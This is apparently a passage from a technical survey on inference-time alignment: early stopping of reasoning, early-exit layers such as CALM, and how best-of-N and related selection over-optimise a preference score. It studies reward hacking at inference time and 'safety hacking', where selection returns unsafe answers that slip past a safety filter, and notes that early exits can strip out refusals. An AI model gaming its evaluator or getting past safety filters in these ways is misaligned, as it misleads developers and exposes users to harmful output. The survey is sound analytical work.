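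Cheshmi and colleagues attribute Qwen's gains to early rejection freeing places for new candidates. But both versions of the search keep a quarter of the candidates and write four continuations of each, so the number of places is the same. The evaluator may instead misjudge Qwen's long, exploratory steps and judge fragments of equal length more accurately. The effect of early rejection depends on the model, so a developer has to measure it.

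### Stopping a line of reasoning

Some models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and much of it may be unnecessary. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied three such models with 32 billion parameters on five benchmarks. Between 84% and 89% of the chains contained only one distinct answer, which the models proposed about 5 to 9 times on average before they stopped.

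Stopping at the first proposal would therefore leave the answer unchanged in at least 84% of cases. The remaining cases are harder and include those in which the model corrects a mistake. Chains with three or more distinct answers contained 17 to 27 proposals on average. A useful rule has to stop the repetitive chains and let those whose answer changes continue.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues describe earlier work that used probes to predict, partway through the reasoning, whether the model's current answer is correct. When the probe's score is high enough, the program ends the reasoning and has the model write its final answer.

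Their own method shortens the reasoning with a steering vector. After each proposed answer, they had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9, then took the difference between the average hidden states for 100 high ratings and 100 low ones. Adding this vector, starting at a proposal in the middle of the chain, saved an average of 1,323 tokens and 4.2 further proposals, with little loss of accuracy. Subtracting it made the chains longer.

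These results show that the vector influences when a model stops, but not that the stated confidence would make a good stopping rule. The correlation between the rating and whether the model stopped at that point was only 0.15. The maximum possible was 0.59, because far more proposals lead to further reasoning than to a final answer.

A program can also use a probe's score to end a chain that is likely to fail. Suppose a model solves 60% of a certain type of problem, an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, and the program can check the result and try again. Halfway through an attempt, finishing takes another 5,000 tokens. A new attempt yields an average of 0.6 solutions per 10,000 tokens, or 0.3 per 5,000, so finishing the current one is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 30%. This threshold should fall as the attempt nears its end, because fewer tokens remain to be written.

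### Why a high preference score is no reason to stop

Correctness probes and preference evaluators suit different stopping decisions. Once a model has found the answer to a mathematics problem, further reasoning can't make that answer more correct, so a probe's 95% confidence in the answer is a good reason to stop. That confidence doesn't measure whether a reader will find the explanation clear or polite.

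A recipe or a letter has no comparable point at which the rest is redundant, and a reader still needs the second half of a recipe even if the first half scores well. The program can therefore use a preference evaluator's score to decide which candidates to drop, but it can't return a fragment just because the fragment scores well. It can stop early only if the answer has reached a natural stopping point and more text would make it worse. To detect this, the program needs to compare the predicted score of continuing with the score of ending now. It could use a value function to do so.

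Users of a reasoning model often read only the final answer, so the score of a paragraph of reasoning matters only if it predicts how much they will like that answer. An ordinary preference evaluator has little basis for this prediction, but a value function trained on chains of reasoning could learn to make it.

### CALM: leaving the network early

Layer-level exit keeps the whole answer but skips part of the network for some of its tokens. The method that Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, known as CALM, compares a confidence measure with a threshold after each layer:

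$$\text{exit at the first layer } i \text{ where } c_t^i \ge \lambda_t$$

Here $c_t^i$ is the confidence at layer $i$ for the token at position $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the threshold. If no layer reaches the threshold, the token comes from the last layer as usual.

Schuster and colleagues tried three measures of confidence:

- the gap between the two highest token probabilities;
- the cosine similarity between the hidden states of the current layer and the one before;
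- the output of a small classifier that predicts whether the layer's choice of token matches the last layer's.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8. An intermediate layer that gives "Hackers" 73% and "Never" 27% has a gap of 0.46, so the computation continues. A layer that gives one word 95% and the next 4% has a gap of 0.91, so the program uses that layer's top word.

An error early in an answer affects more of the following text than one near the end. Schuster and colleagues confirmed this by replacing single tokens at different positions and comparing the results with the original text. They therefore let the threshold fall as the answer grows:

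$$\lambda_t = 0.9\,\lambda + 0.1\, e^{-\tau t/N}$$

Here $N$ is the maximum length, and $\tau$ is a setting that controls how fast the threshold falls. The program limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\tau = 4$, the threshold starts at 0.82, drops to 0.76 a quarter of the way through, and ends at 0.72.

### The hidden states that later tokens need

If token 10 exits at layer 3 and token 11 needs all eight layers, the upper layers have to attend to hidden states of token 10 that the program never computed. Computing them at that point would cancel the saving from exiting early. CALM instead copies token 10's layer 3 state to the layers above and applies each layer's own key and value matrices to it, which takes much less computation than running the full layers.

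To measure the damage from copying the hidden state alone, Schuster and colleagues used an artificial rule that exits at the earliest layer whose top-ranked token matches the last layer's. An 8-layer T5 model summarized news articles, and the summaries were scored by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference summaries. The model scored 38.24 using an average of 1.53 layers per token, compared with 38.32 using all eight. When they copied the finished keys and values instead, the score fell to 23.02.

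The copied states therefore did little harm, but the rule depends on the last layer's choice, which a real confidence measure can only estimate in advance. Using real measures, Schuster and colleagues report speed-ups of up to three times across several tasks. These were small models from 2022, and Wei and colleagues found less computation to skip in newer models.

Running several answers together reduces the saving further. *An Efficient Inference Framework for Early-exit Large Language Models* (Miao, Yan et al., 2025) describes a system in which the model exits only when every answer in the batch has passed the threshold at some layer. If each of 16 answers independently has an 80% chance of having passed by a given layer, the chance that all 16 have passed is only 2.8%.

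Miao and colleagues rebuilt CALM with two T5 models. Exits skipped 53% to 67% of the decoder's layers with only a small loss in summary quality, but the system generated at most 25% more tokens per second, according to the paper. One of the speeds it lists would imply a 59% gain, but that figure is probably a misprint. Bae (2025), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms*, warns that letting individual tokens exit early can even reduce a batch's throughput.

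### Learned exits and thresholds that adapt

Zeng, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *ConsistentEE*, replace the confidence threshold with a small network at each layer that chooses between exiting and continuing. They train these networks by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = -H - \alpha i$$

for an exit at layer $i$, where $H$ is the loss on the reference token and $\alpha$ is the price of a layer. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.02 and the loss is 0.50 at layer 8, 0.10 at layer 16 and 0.05 at layer 32. The rewards are −0.66, −0.42 and −0.69, so the network should learn to exit at layer 16.

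Older early-exit methods train every layer to predict every example correctly, which shallow layers often can't do. ConsistentEE, by Zeng and colleagues, trains only the layer where an example exits to predict it correctly. In tests on general instructions with LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, it performed about as well as CALM at speed-ups below two times and better above that. Zeng and colleagues measured speed-up by layers skipped rather than time, and quality by how closely the text resembled the full model's, so their results don't show which answers people would prefer.

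A fixed threshold or exit policy may fail when the prompts change, and an early layer can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) addresses both problems with a method called UAT, which multiplies the layer's confidence by a reliability score from a separate network that estimates whether the prediction is correct. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. A layer with confidence 0.9 and reliability 0.6 scores 0.54, so the program continues to the next layer. If that layer has confidence 0.85 and reliability 0.9, it scores 0.77 and the program exits.

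The product of the confidence and the reliability probably underestimates the chance that the answer is correct. If both are 0.9, each indicates a 90% chance, but their product is 0.81.

UAT chooses the threshold while it runs, treating the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. Each use of a threshold produces what Bajpai and Hanawal call a "reward", which is the product minus a penalty for every layer used. The program favours thresholds with the highest rewards so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Bajpai and Hanawal report speed-ups of 1.7 to 2.1 times with a performance loss below 2%. The reward measures predicted correctness and computation, not human preference.

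CALM chooses its threshold on a set of prompts reserved for calibration so that, with a probability of, say, 95%, the average difference between the early-exit text and the full model's text stays below a chosen limit. The guarantee covers only the average over prompts that resemble the calibration set, so an individual answer can exceed the limit.

### Letting a preference score choose the layer

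None of these methods uses a preference score to decide where a token exits. The constructions that follow are untested illustrations of how one could do so.

The score could adjust CALM's threshold while the model writes. Let $V_t$ be the predicted final score of the unfinished answer, $V^\star$ the score the developer wants, and $s$ the standard deviation of final scores:

$$\lambda_t' = \lambda_t + \kappa\, \frac{V^\star - V_t}{s}$$

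If the answer's predicted score is low, the threshold rises and more tokens use the full network. With $\lambda_t = 0.8$, $\kappa = 0.1$, a target of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, a predicted score of 5 lowers the threshold to 0.7 and a predicted score of 1 raises it to 0.9. A token with a confidence of 0.8 would exit early at the 0.7 threshold but not at 0.9.

There are good reasons to doubt that this would work well. A low predicted score shows that the answer is poor, but running the upper layers may not improve it. If the model lacks the relevant knowledge, running more layers only adds computation. If an earlier exit caused the problem, raising the threshold afterwards leaves the bad text in place unless the program also rewrites it.

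The score would also have to take very little computation. An evaluator as large as the generator would use more computation than the exits save, so only a small value function on the hidden states is practical. It would have to take its input from a layer that every token reaches, because tokens that exit early have no last-layer states.

Calibrating the threshold by preference seems more promising, because it uses complete answers and needs no evaluator during writing. CALM's guarantee accepts any bounded measure of the difference between two texts. A developer could use the Bradley–Terry probability that a reader prefers the full model's answer to the early-exit version:

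$$D = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{full}} - r_{\text{early}})}}$$

Equal scores give 0.5, so the developer might require an average of at most 0.55. If one threshold averaged 0.52 on the calibration prompts, the developer would need about 1,700 prompts to certify the limit with 95% confidence using Hoeffding's inequality. Testing several thresholds could require more. The guarantee would cover only the evaluator's scores, not the preferences of real readers.

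Preference scores could also replace the first term of ConsistentEE's reward or the predicted correctness in UAT. Either change would make learning harder, because ConsistentEE would have to learn thousands of decisions about tokens and layers from one score for a finished answer, and UAT would receive feedback only once per answer.

### Whether late layers hold what preference training added

Early exits could make preferred behaviour less likely even if they hardly change the text on average. Suppose an intermediate layer strongly favours "Hackers" as the first word of the bank-account answer, and preference training has made the last few layers change it to "Never". Exiting at the intermediate layer because its prediction has high confidence would then replace the refusal with an explanation.

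CALM's average guarantee might not reveal this. If harmful requests make up 1% of the calibration prompts and every refusal of those requests becomes an explanation, the average difference rises by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.05 could still hold. Developers should therefore test refusals and other rare but important behaviours separately.

The evidence on where models store such behaviour is indirect. Wedgwood and colleagues edit preference-related features in late layers because those features have more influence on what the model writes. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues found that vectors that change whether a model reconsiders its answer worked well from the middle layers onwards. A vector built from the difference between final and earlier proposals kept its effect up to the last layers. Both results suggest that late layers matter for behaviour, but intervening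 successfully at a layer doesn't prove that the behaviour originates there.

Comparing a preference-trained model with the version from before that training would answer the question more directly. The developer would run both models on the same text, convert the hidden states at every layer into token probabilities, and record the layer at which the models begin to favour different tokens. If the differences appear only in the last few layers, early exits will often remove them. If they appear by the middle layers, exits after that point should be safer, although the copied hidden states could still change later text. The comparison needs prompts on which the two models behave differently, since they will agree at every layer on most tokens.

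## When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

Gates, steering and answer-level exits all make high-scoring text more common. Past some point, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. This is called over-optimisation, and selection alone can cause it, without any training.

### How selection picks out errors

Suppose the score is the sum of real quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, the highest-scoring of 64 answers then scores 3.3 standard deviations of quality above the mean, and half of that lead is error. Its real quality is 1.65 standard deviations above the mean, while choosing by quality itself would give 2.34. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

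An inflated score isn't harmful in itself, and in this example quality still rises with every increase in $N$. Quality falls only if the worst errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Suppose 1% of answers are worthless but have an elaborate layout that the evaluator scores above everything else. Best-of-N returns one of them 15% of the time at $N = 16$, 47% at $N = 64$ and 92% at $N = 256$.

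An evaluator's average error is therefore a poor guide to the danger. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the opposite extreme, an evaluator that adds the same constant to every score. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks the answers perfectly, so a larger $N$ never makes the result worse.

### One turn or none

Khalaf and colleagues describe each answer by its score percentile $x$, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. If no two answers have the same score, the percentiles of random answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The percentile of the highest-scoring of $N$ random answers then has density $N x^{N-1}$, which shifts towards 1 as $N$ grows.

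They define inference-time reward hacking as the existence of a threshold beyond which stronger selection lowers average real quality while the average score and the KL divergence keep rising. Let $\theta$ be the strength of selection, $p_\theta(x)$ the density of the chosen percentile, and $q(x)$ the real quality at percentile $x$. The average real quality is

$$f(\theta) = \int_0^1 q(x)\, p_\theta(x)\, dx$$

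Their theorem states that $f$ either moves in one direction only or turns exactly once. It assumes three things:

- Stronger selection always favours higher percentiles. For any two settings, the ratio of the stronger one's density to the weaker one's rises with $x$.
- The derivative of $\log p_\theta(x)$ with respect to $\theta$ is continuous and also rises with $x$.
- Real quality is bounded.

Best-of-N meets the first two conditions. As an example, let real quality be $x - x^9$. It rises with the score up to the 76th percentile and falls to zero at the top. The average of $x^k$ under best-of-N is $N/(N+k)$, so

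$$f(N) = \frac{N}{N+1} - \frac{N}{N+9}$$

The KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference model is $\log N - (N-1)/N$.

| $N$ | Average score percentile | Average real quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.40 | 1.31 |
| 16 | 94% | 0.30 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98% | 0.11 | 3.17 |

Quality peaks at $N = 3$. At $N = 9$ it is the same as if we had returned the first answer, and at any larger $N$ it is worse. At $N = 64$ most of the quality is gone, but the KL divergence is still only 3.17, so a low divergence doesn't show that the answers are good.

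The theorem is false for some bounded quality curves, although Khalaf and colleagues state it for all of them. Suppose quality is 1 up to the 80th percentile, 0 from there to the 98th, 1 again up to the 99.9th, and 0 above that. Average quality under best-of-N is then 0.82 at $N = 1$, 0.27 at 12, 0.81 at 150 and 0.37 at 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof fails because it applies a rule about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with $\theta$.

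A weaker statement does hold for best-of-N. Integrating by parts and differentiating gives

$$f'(N) = \int_0^1 q'(x)\,(-\ln x)\, x^N\, dx$$

The factor $x^N$ puts more weight on high percentiles as $N$ grows. As a result, average quality can't turn (switch between rising and falling) more often than the quality curve $q$ does. The curve $x - x^9$ turns once, so average quality in the example above turns at most once. There could be more turns if an evaluator overrates two different kinds of answer, or if we average over prompts whose quality peaks at different values of $N$.

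### The four patterns

With at most one turn, real quality can follow four patterns as $N$ grows. The quality curves in the table are illustrations.

| Pattern | Quality curve | $N=1$ | $N=3$ | $N=16$ | $N=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | $x$ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Rise, then fall (reward hacking) | $x - x^9$ | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Fall, then rise ("reward grokking") | $1 - x + x^9$ | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
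| Steady decline | $1 - x$ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

A developer who tested only $N = 1$ and $N = 3$ would draw the wrong conclusion about larger pools in both middle rows.

Khalaf and colleagues offer a shortcut that identifies the pattern from the slope of the quality curve at its two ends. If the curve rises at the low end and falls at the high end, average quality should rise and then fall as $N$ grows. The slope at the high end determines what happens at very large $N$, but the slope at the low end doesn't reliably predict what happens near $N = 1$, where every part of the curve matters. For example, $x(1-x)^3$ has a slope of 1 at the low end and 0 at the high end, so the shortcut predicts steady improvement, but average quality falls from 0.050 at $N = 1$ to 0.033 at $N = 2$ and 0.021 at $N = 3$. Measuring quality at several values of $N$ is safer.

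### Selecting less aggressively

The simplest remedy is a smaller $N$. Soft best-of-N instead draws $N$ answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. At $\lambda = 0$ every answer is equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. A developer can therefore keep $N$ large and lower $\lambda$ to weaken the selection, but has to set both values.

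Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduce, has one setting. The program draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, writes that many answers and returns the highest-scoring one. The chosen percentile has the density

$$p_\mu(x) = (\mu x + 1)\, e^{\mu(x-1)}$$

Best-of-Poisson, which uses only $\mu + 1$ answers on average, gives almost the same distribution as weighting the reference distribution by $e^{\lambda x}$, the form of the ideal distribution $\pi^*$. When the two distributions have the same average score, their KL divergences from the reference model differ by at most 0.007. However, this result applies to scores converted to percentiles. Weighting by $e^{r/\beta}$ with raw Bradley–Terry scores gives a different distribution, especially if a few scores are far above the rest.

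Soft best-of-N and best-of-Poisson can still over-optimise when $\lambda$ or $\mu$ is high, and they don't always beat best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$. For example, suppose scores are percentiles and an answer with score $x$ has quality $x - x^9$. The average quality from soft best-of-N with a very large pool peaks at about 0.47, near $\lambda = 3.5$, and best-of-Poisson peaks at 0.48, near $\mu = 2.5$, while best-of-3 reaches 0.50. Exponential weighting gives the best trade-off between score and divergence by putting more probability on the very top scores, but in this example those scores belong to the worst answers.

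### HedgeTune

HedgeTune is an algorithm for finding the best setting. It requires a sample of answers with both the evaluator's score and a measure of real quality. It converts the scores to percentiles and looks for the setting at which a further increase would no longer change average quality. For best-of-N, the condition is

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + N \ln u)\, u^{N-1}\, du = 0$$

For $q = x - x^9$ this reduces to $1/(N+1)^2 = 9/(N+9)^2$, so $N + 9 = 3(N+1)$ and $N = 3$.

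For soft best-of-N, the covariance between quality and score within the pool, calculated under the selection probabilities, must average zero, so favouring high scores more strongly would no longer favour better answers. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee of a single turning point doesn't cover soft best-of-N, and that the calculation can be numerically unstable for this method.

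Calibration happens once, before deployment, so a developer can measure quality with a judge that is too slow or expensive to use on every answer. If that judge shares the evaluator's mistakes, the chosen setting will still be too strong. The curve may turn more than once, so the developer should also use the sample to compute all of it instead of stopping at the first solution.

### Tests with a known target

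In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues had a small Pythia model write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They treated one evaluator's scores as real quality and built a faulty evaluator by reversing the top of the ranking. They then measured the chance that the chosen summary beat a random one by at least 10% in real quality. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with the best $\lambda$ did about 10% better on this measure than ordinary best-of-N, starting at about 50 answers. Because they built the decline into the test, it shows how well soft best-of-N works but not how often the decline occurs.

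A second test used evaluators whose errors arose in training. Khalaf and colleagues used 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 AlpacaFarm prompts, all written by a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. Scores from AlpacaRM, an established evaluator, served as the measure of real quality. They trained evaluators with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 of AlpacaRM's preferences, with either none or 25% of the labels wrong. With some of these evaluators, real quality rose and then fell, and tuning $N$, $\mu$ or $\lambda$ recovered the peak. Others disagreed with AlpacaRM so much that it was best not to select at all.

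These evaluators are tiny by current standards, and the target is also a learned evaluator, not human readers. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also found soft selection of limited use in robot-control models with 75 candidate actions. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of evaluator error.

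### Why a larger pool needs a different rule

In best-of-N, a larger $N$ makes it more likely that the pool contains a good answer, but it also makes the selection more aggressive. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the cost of tying the two together. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the evaluator's mean squared error on the reference model's answers. Let $C$ measure how much more common good answers are under the policy one would like to match than under the reference model. The expected loss of quality compared with that policy is then at most of the order

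$$\frac{R_{\max}\, C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the top of the quality scale. The term with $\sqrt{N}$ has a simple explanation. Best-of-N can make a given answer at most $N$ times as common as it was, so the mean squared error on the chosen answers is at most $N\varepsilon^2$.

Suppose $R_{\max} = 1$, $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the bound is 1.03 at $N = 10$, 0.20 at 100, 0.33 at 1,000 and 1.00 at 10,000. It is lowest near $N = 160$, but finding that value requires knowing $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which vary from prompt to prompt. Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases no value of $N$ gets the loss below the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Their own method has a loss proportional to $\varepsilon$, which is the best possible.

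That method separates the size of the pool from the strength of selection. It aims for the distribution

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \max\left\{0,\ \frac{r(x,y) - \lambda(x)}{\beta}\right\}$$

The cut-off $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers below it get no probability, and above it an answer's weight grows in a straight line with its score. The program works in three steps:

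1. It draws $N$ answers, scores them, and finds the cut-off at which their average weight is 1.
2. It draws further answers and accepts each one with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. It returns the first accepted answer, or one final draw if it accepts none of $N$.

Huang and colleagues call this pessimism, because the rule treats scores with little evidence behind them cautiously. For any fixed $\beta$ and a large enough $N$, the loss has an upper limit that doesn't depend on $N$. Quality can still fall as $N$ grows, but only until the loss reaches this limit. The method needs an upper bound on the scores and a good value of $\beta$, and the ideal $\beta$ again depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$.

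### Why a KL penalty is not enough

The KL penalty in the shared aim works poorly against rare, overrated answers, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how much more common an answer becomes. If steering raises an answer's probability from one in a million to 10%, the KL divergence is about 1.06. The pessimistic rule comes from a penalty on the $\chi^2$ divergence, which grows with the square of the change. For the same change, the $\chi^2$ divergence is about 5,000 under Huang and colleagues' definition, which includes a factor of one half.

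The selection rules differ in the same way. Suppose one answer in 10,000 wrongly scores 1.0 and all the others score 0.5. At $\beta = 0.05$, the exponential weights of the KL-penalised aim multiply the overrated answer's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so it takes 69% of the total probability. The pessimistic rule at $\beta = 0.05$ gives it a weight of 11, or 0.11% of the total probability. The values of $\beta$ aren't comparable between the two rules, and a larger $\beta$ would help the KL penalty here. But Huang and colleagues note that for some problems no value of $\beta$ gives the KL-penalised distribution the pessimistic rule's guarantee.

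In their tests on GSM8K with a preference evaluator called OASST, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while the pessimistic rule's accuracy kept rising or levelled off. They also report several cases in which the pessimistic rule's best result was better than that of best-of-N.

The drawback of caution is that the penalty treats a rare excellent answer the same as a rare overrated one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion when the goal is a high win rate rather than high average quality. Best-of-N is still open to over-optimisation, but a variant that provably avoids it may be too conservative in practice.

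### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A narrower penalty applies only to answers that look unfamiliar to the evaluator. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the evaluator's hidden state for typical answers from the reference model. On an unusual answer the prediction is worse, so they use its squared error as a penalty:

$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, \lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y) \rVert^2$$

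Here $T$ is the evaluator's hidden state at a chosen layer and $P$ is the prediction. The program then returns the answer with the highest reduced score. Training $P$ needs sample answers but no labels, and each answer takes about as much extra computation as an ordinary score does.

They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OASST, measuring how often the chosen answer was correct. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any $N$, then the accuracy at $N = 512$, in percent.

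| Problems | Score alone | Score and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 / 71.5 | 82.6 / 81.1 | 81.3 / 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 13.6 / 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 / 1.7 | 18.5 / 11.0 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

The penalty prevents most of the decline on GSM8K. Accuracy there still drops 1.5 points from its peak in Yu and colleagues' figures, although they describe it as improving steadily with $N$. On the two harder sets, ignoring the evaluator's score and choosing the most familiar answer worked better than using the score in any way. OASST had learned to predict what people prefer, and on these problems following its scores led to wrong answers.

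Part of the gain may come from the penalty working as a format check. The instructions asked for the final number in a set format, which familiar answers tend to follow. In the example that Yu and colleagues discuss, the overrated answer lacked this format and the answer that the penalty favoured had it. The choice of features also matters. When the small network learned to imitate a random network, accuracy at $N = 512$ was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% when it imitated the evaluator. In open-ended writing, the method risks penalising original answers because they are unfamiliar too, but these tests didn't cover that kind of writing.

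### A preference score behind a safety filter

Many systems remove answers that a safety model rejects, then return the remaining answer with the highest preference score. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show how the two models' mistakes can combine. The safety model misses a few unsafe answers, and if the preference evaluator scores those highly, a larger $N$ makes the system more likely to return one. They call this outcome safety hacking.

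Suppose 1% of all draws are unsafe answers that pass the filter and score higher than any safe answer. The chance of returning one after $N$ draws is $1 - 0.99^N$, or 63% at $N = 100$ and 99% at $N = 500$. In general, the outcome depends on whether safe or unsafe answers are more common at the very top of the score range. If unsafe answers dominate there, the chance of returning one approaches certainty as $N$ grows, even if the filter makes very few mistakes. Wachi and colleagues construct cases in which the program ends up returning an unsafe answer even when the average errors of both models are arbitrarily small. A filter's average accuracy therefore doesn't show how safe the whole system is.

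They tested this with 714 harmful prompts and 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and a separate classifier from HarmBench judged which were unsafe. When an evaluator called Beaver chose among the answers that passed the filter, the share of unsafe results rose from 9.1% at $N = 1$ to 13.4% at $N = 256$. At $N = 256$, no safe answer had passed the filter in 1.6% of cases, and an unsafe answer outscored every safe one in another 11.7%.

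Replacing Beaver with Skywork, a newer evaluator, while keeping the same answers and filter, lowered the unsafe share at $N = 256$ to 6.8%. More selection made the system safer with Skywork but less safe with Beaver. HarmBench's classifier also makes mistakes, but both comparisons used the same labels.

Wachi and colleagues also adapted the pessimistic rule to answers that pass the filter. If a share $\kappa$ of these is unsafe, the chance of returning an unsafe one differs from $\kappa$ by at most

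$$\sqrt{(C - 1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

where $C$ now measures how far selection departs from picking at random among them. The limit doesn't depend on $N$, but it can be loose. With $\kappa = 1\%$ and $C = 2$, the chance could still be as high as 11%. The rule also restrains helpful selection. With Skywork at $N = 256$ it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, more than the 6.8% for simply taking the highest score.

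### LARA's calibrated penalty

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), the method of Chittepu and colleagues, combines the two scores instead of filtering. One evaluator supplies a helpfulness score $r$ and another a harm score $c$, called the cost. The program selects by

$$r_\lambda(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)$$

The developer chooses a limit $\tau$ for the average cost, and calibration finds the smallest $\lambda$ that meets it. The program draws several answers to each calibration prompt from the reference model, weights each answer by $e^{r_\lambda/\beta}$, and computes the weighted average cost. Raising $\lambda$ never increases this average, so a binary search finds the right value.

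The limit applies to the average, so it allows some harmful answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of answers are harmful and have $r = 6$ and $c = 2$, while the rest are safe and have $r = 0$ and $c = -1$. With $\tau = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, calibration gives $\lambda = 0.70$. A third of the answers in the weighted distribution are then harmful, but the average still meets the limit because two safe answers offset each harmful one.

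The calibrated $\lambda$ is exact for the weighted distribution, which best-of-N may not follow, although Chittepu and colleagues say that it corresponds exactly to the constrained optimum for best-of-N. In the example, harmful answers still have the higher combined score, 4.6 against 0.7, so best-of-N returns a harmful answer whenever the pool contains one. The average cost is within the limit at $N = 16$, where it is −0.55, but it rises to 0.42 at $N = 64$ and 1.77 at $N = 256$. A developer should therefore repeat the calibration with the sampler and the $N$ that the application will use.

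In the paper's own tests, the calibrated value of $\lambda$ worked. For Llama-3.2-3B it was 0.6, and best-of-N met the cost limit at that value but exceeded it at lower ones. A $\lambda$ of 2.0 reduced helpfulness and made the answers only slightly safer. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed with $\lambda$, perhaps because it didn't distinguish helpfulness from harmlessness. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models that also judged the answers.

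The estimate of $\lambda$ provably approaches the right value as the numbers of prompts and answers grow, but the error bound is too loose to help choose those numbers. Even if both scores lie between −1 and 1, $\lambda$ is at most 1 and $\beta = 1$, one part of the bound is about $1{,}545/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ answers per prompt. Getting that part below 0.1 would take about 240 million answers per prompt.

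LARA limits the harm that a learned evaluator predicts, which can differ from the actual harm. An answer can score highest because the evaluators overrate its helpfulness or underrate its harm, and best-of-N selects for both kinds of error. Unlike a hard filter, LARA penalises harm even in answers that the filter would pass, but a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh any penalty.

### What carries over to gates, steering and exits

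Most of these results assume that the program draws complete answers independently from the reference model and scores them once. Wachi and colleagues exclude stepwise search from their theory. They suspect that repeated steering towards high scores could amplify a filter's errors more, but they have no result showing this.

Speculative Rejection starts with independent draws and returns one of them. Any such rule makes an answer at most $N$ times as likely as in a single draw, where $N$ counts every candidate started, so the limit of $N\varepsilon^2$ on the mean squared error still holds. A run that starts 64 candidates and finishes 8 therefore has the same error limit as best-of-64. The density $N x^{N-1}$ no longer applies, because partial scores decide which candidates survive, so the KL formula and the limit on the number of turns don't apply either.

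A gate that chooses the best of $k$ drafts for a segment can make that segment up to $k$ times as common, and these factors multiply across segments. With 8 segments and 4 drafts each, the program generates as many tokens as best-of-4, but it can make an answer up to $4^8 = 65{,}536$ times as common, while best-of-4 can make it at most 4 times as common. The upper limit on the typical error grows from $2\varepsilon$ to $256\varepsilon$. Real gates may stay far below these limits, but counting tokens badly understates how strongly they select. LARA's cost limit also no longer holds exactly when its combined score guides single tokens, and Chittepu and colleagues call that use a heuristic.

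A steering vector can make the model write answers that it would almost never write otherwise, so no number of draws limits the amplification. The error $\varepsilon$ hardly reflects the evaluator's mistakes on such answers, because the reference model almost never writes them. The KL divergence can also be far larger than with best-of-N, as it was with MISVO. The theorem of Khalaf and colleagues could in principle apply to steering strength, but only if increasing the strength always shifted answers towards higher percentiles, which nobody has shown. A developer can still plot real quality against strength, as HedgeTune does for $N$, but has to search the whole range for the peak.

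**Layer-level exits.** This kind of over-optimisation arises here only if a developer uses a preference score to set the exits.

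## What is lost when the evaluator becomes part of the generator

Over-optimisation can happen even when an evaluator only ranks finished answers. The score becomes harder to interpret if it also shapes the text and the hidden states while the model writes.

### Scoring hidden states that steering has moved

Many probes score a hidden state with a dot product, $s = w^\top h$. If the program steers by adding a vector of length $a$ in the direction of $w$, the score rises by $a\lVert w \rVert$. With $w = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, steering with $a = 2$ adds (1.2, 1.6) to the state and 10 to the score. A developer who runs the probe on the steered state will see this gain even if the model writes the same words.

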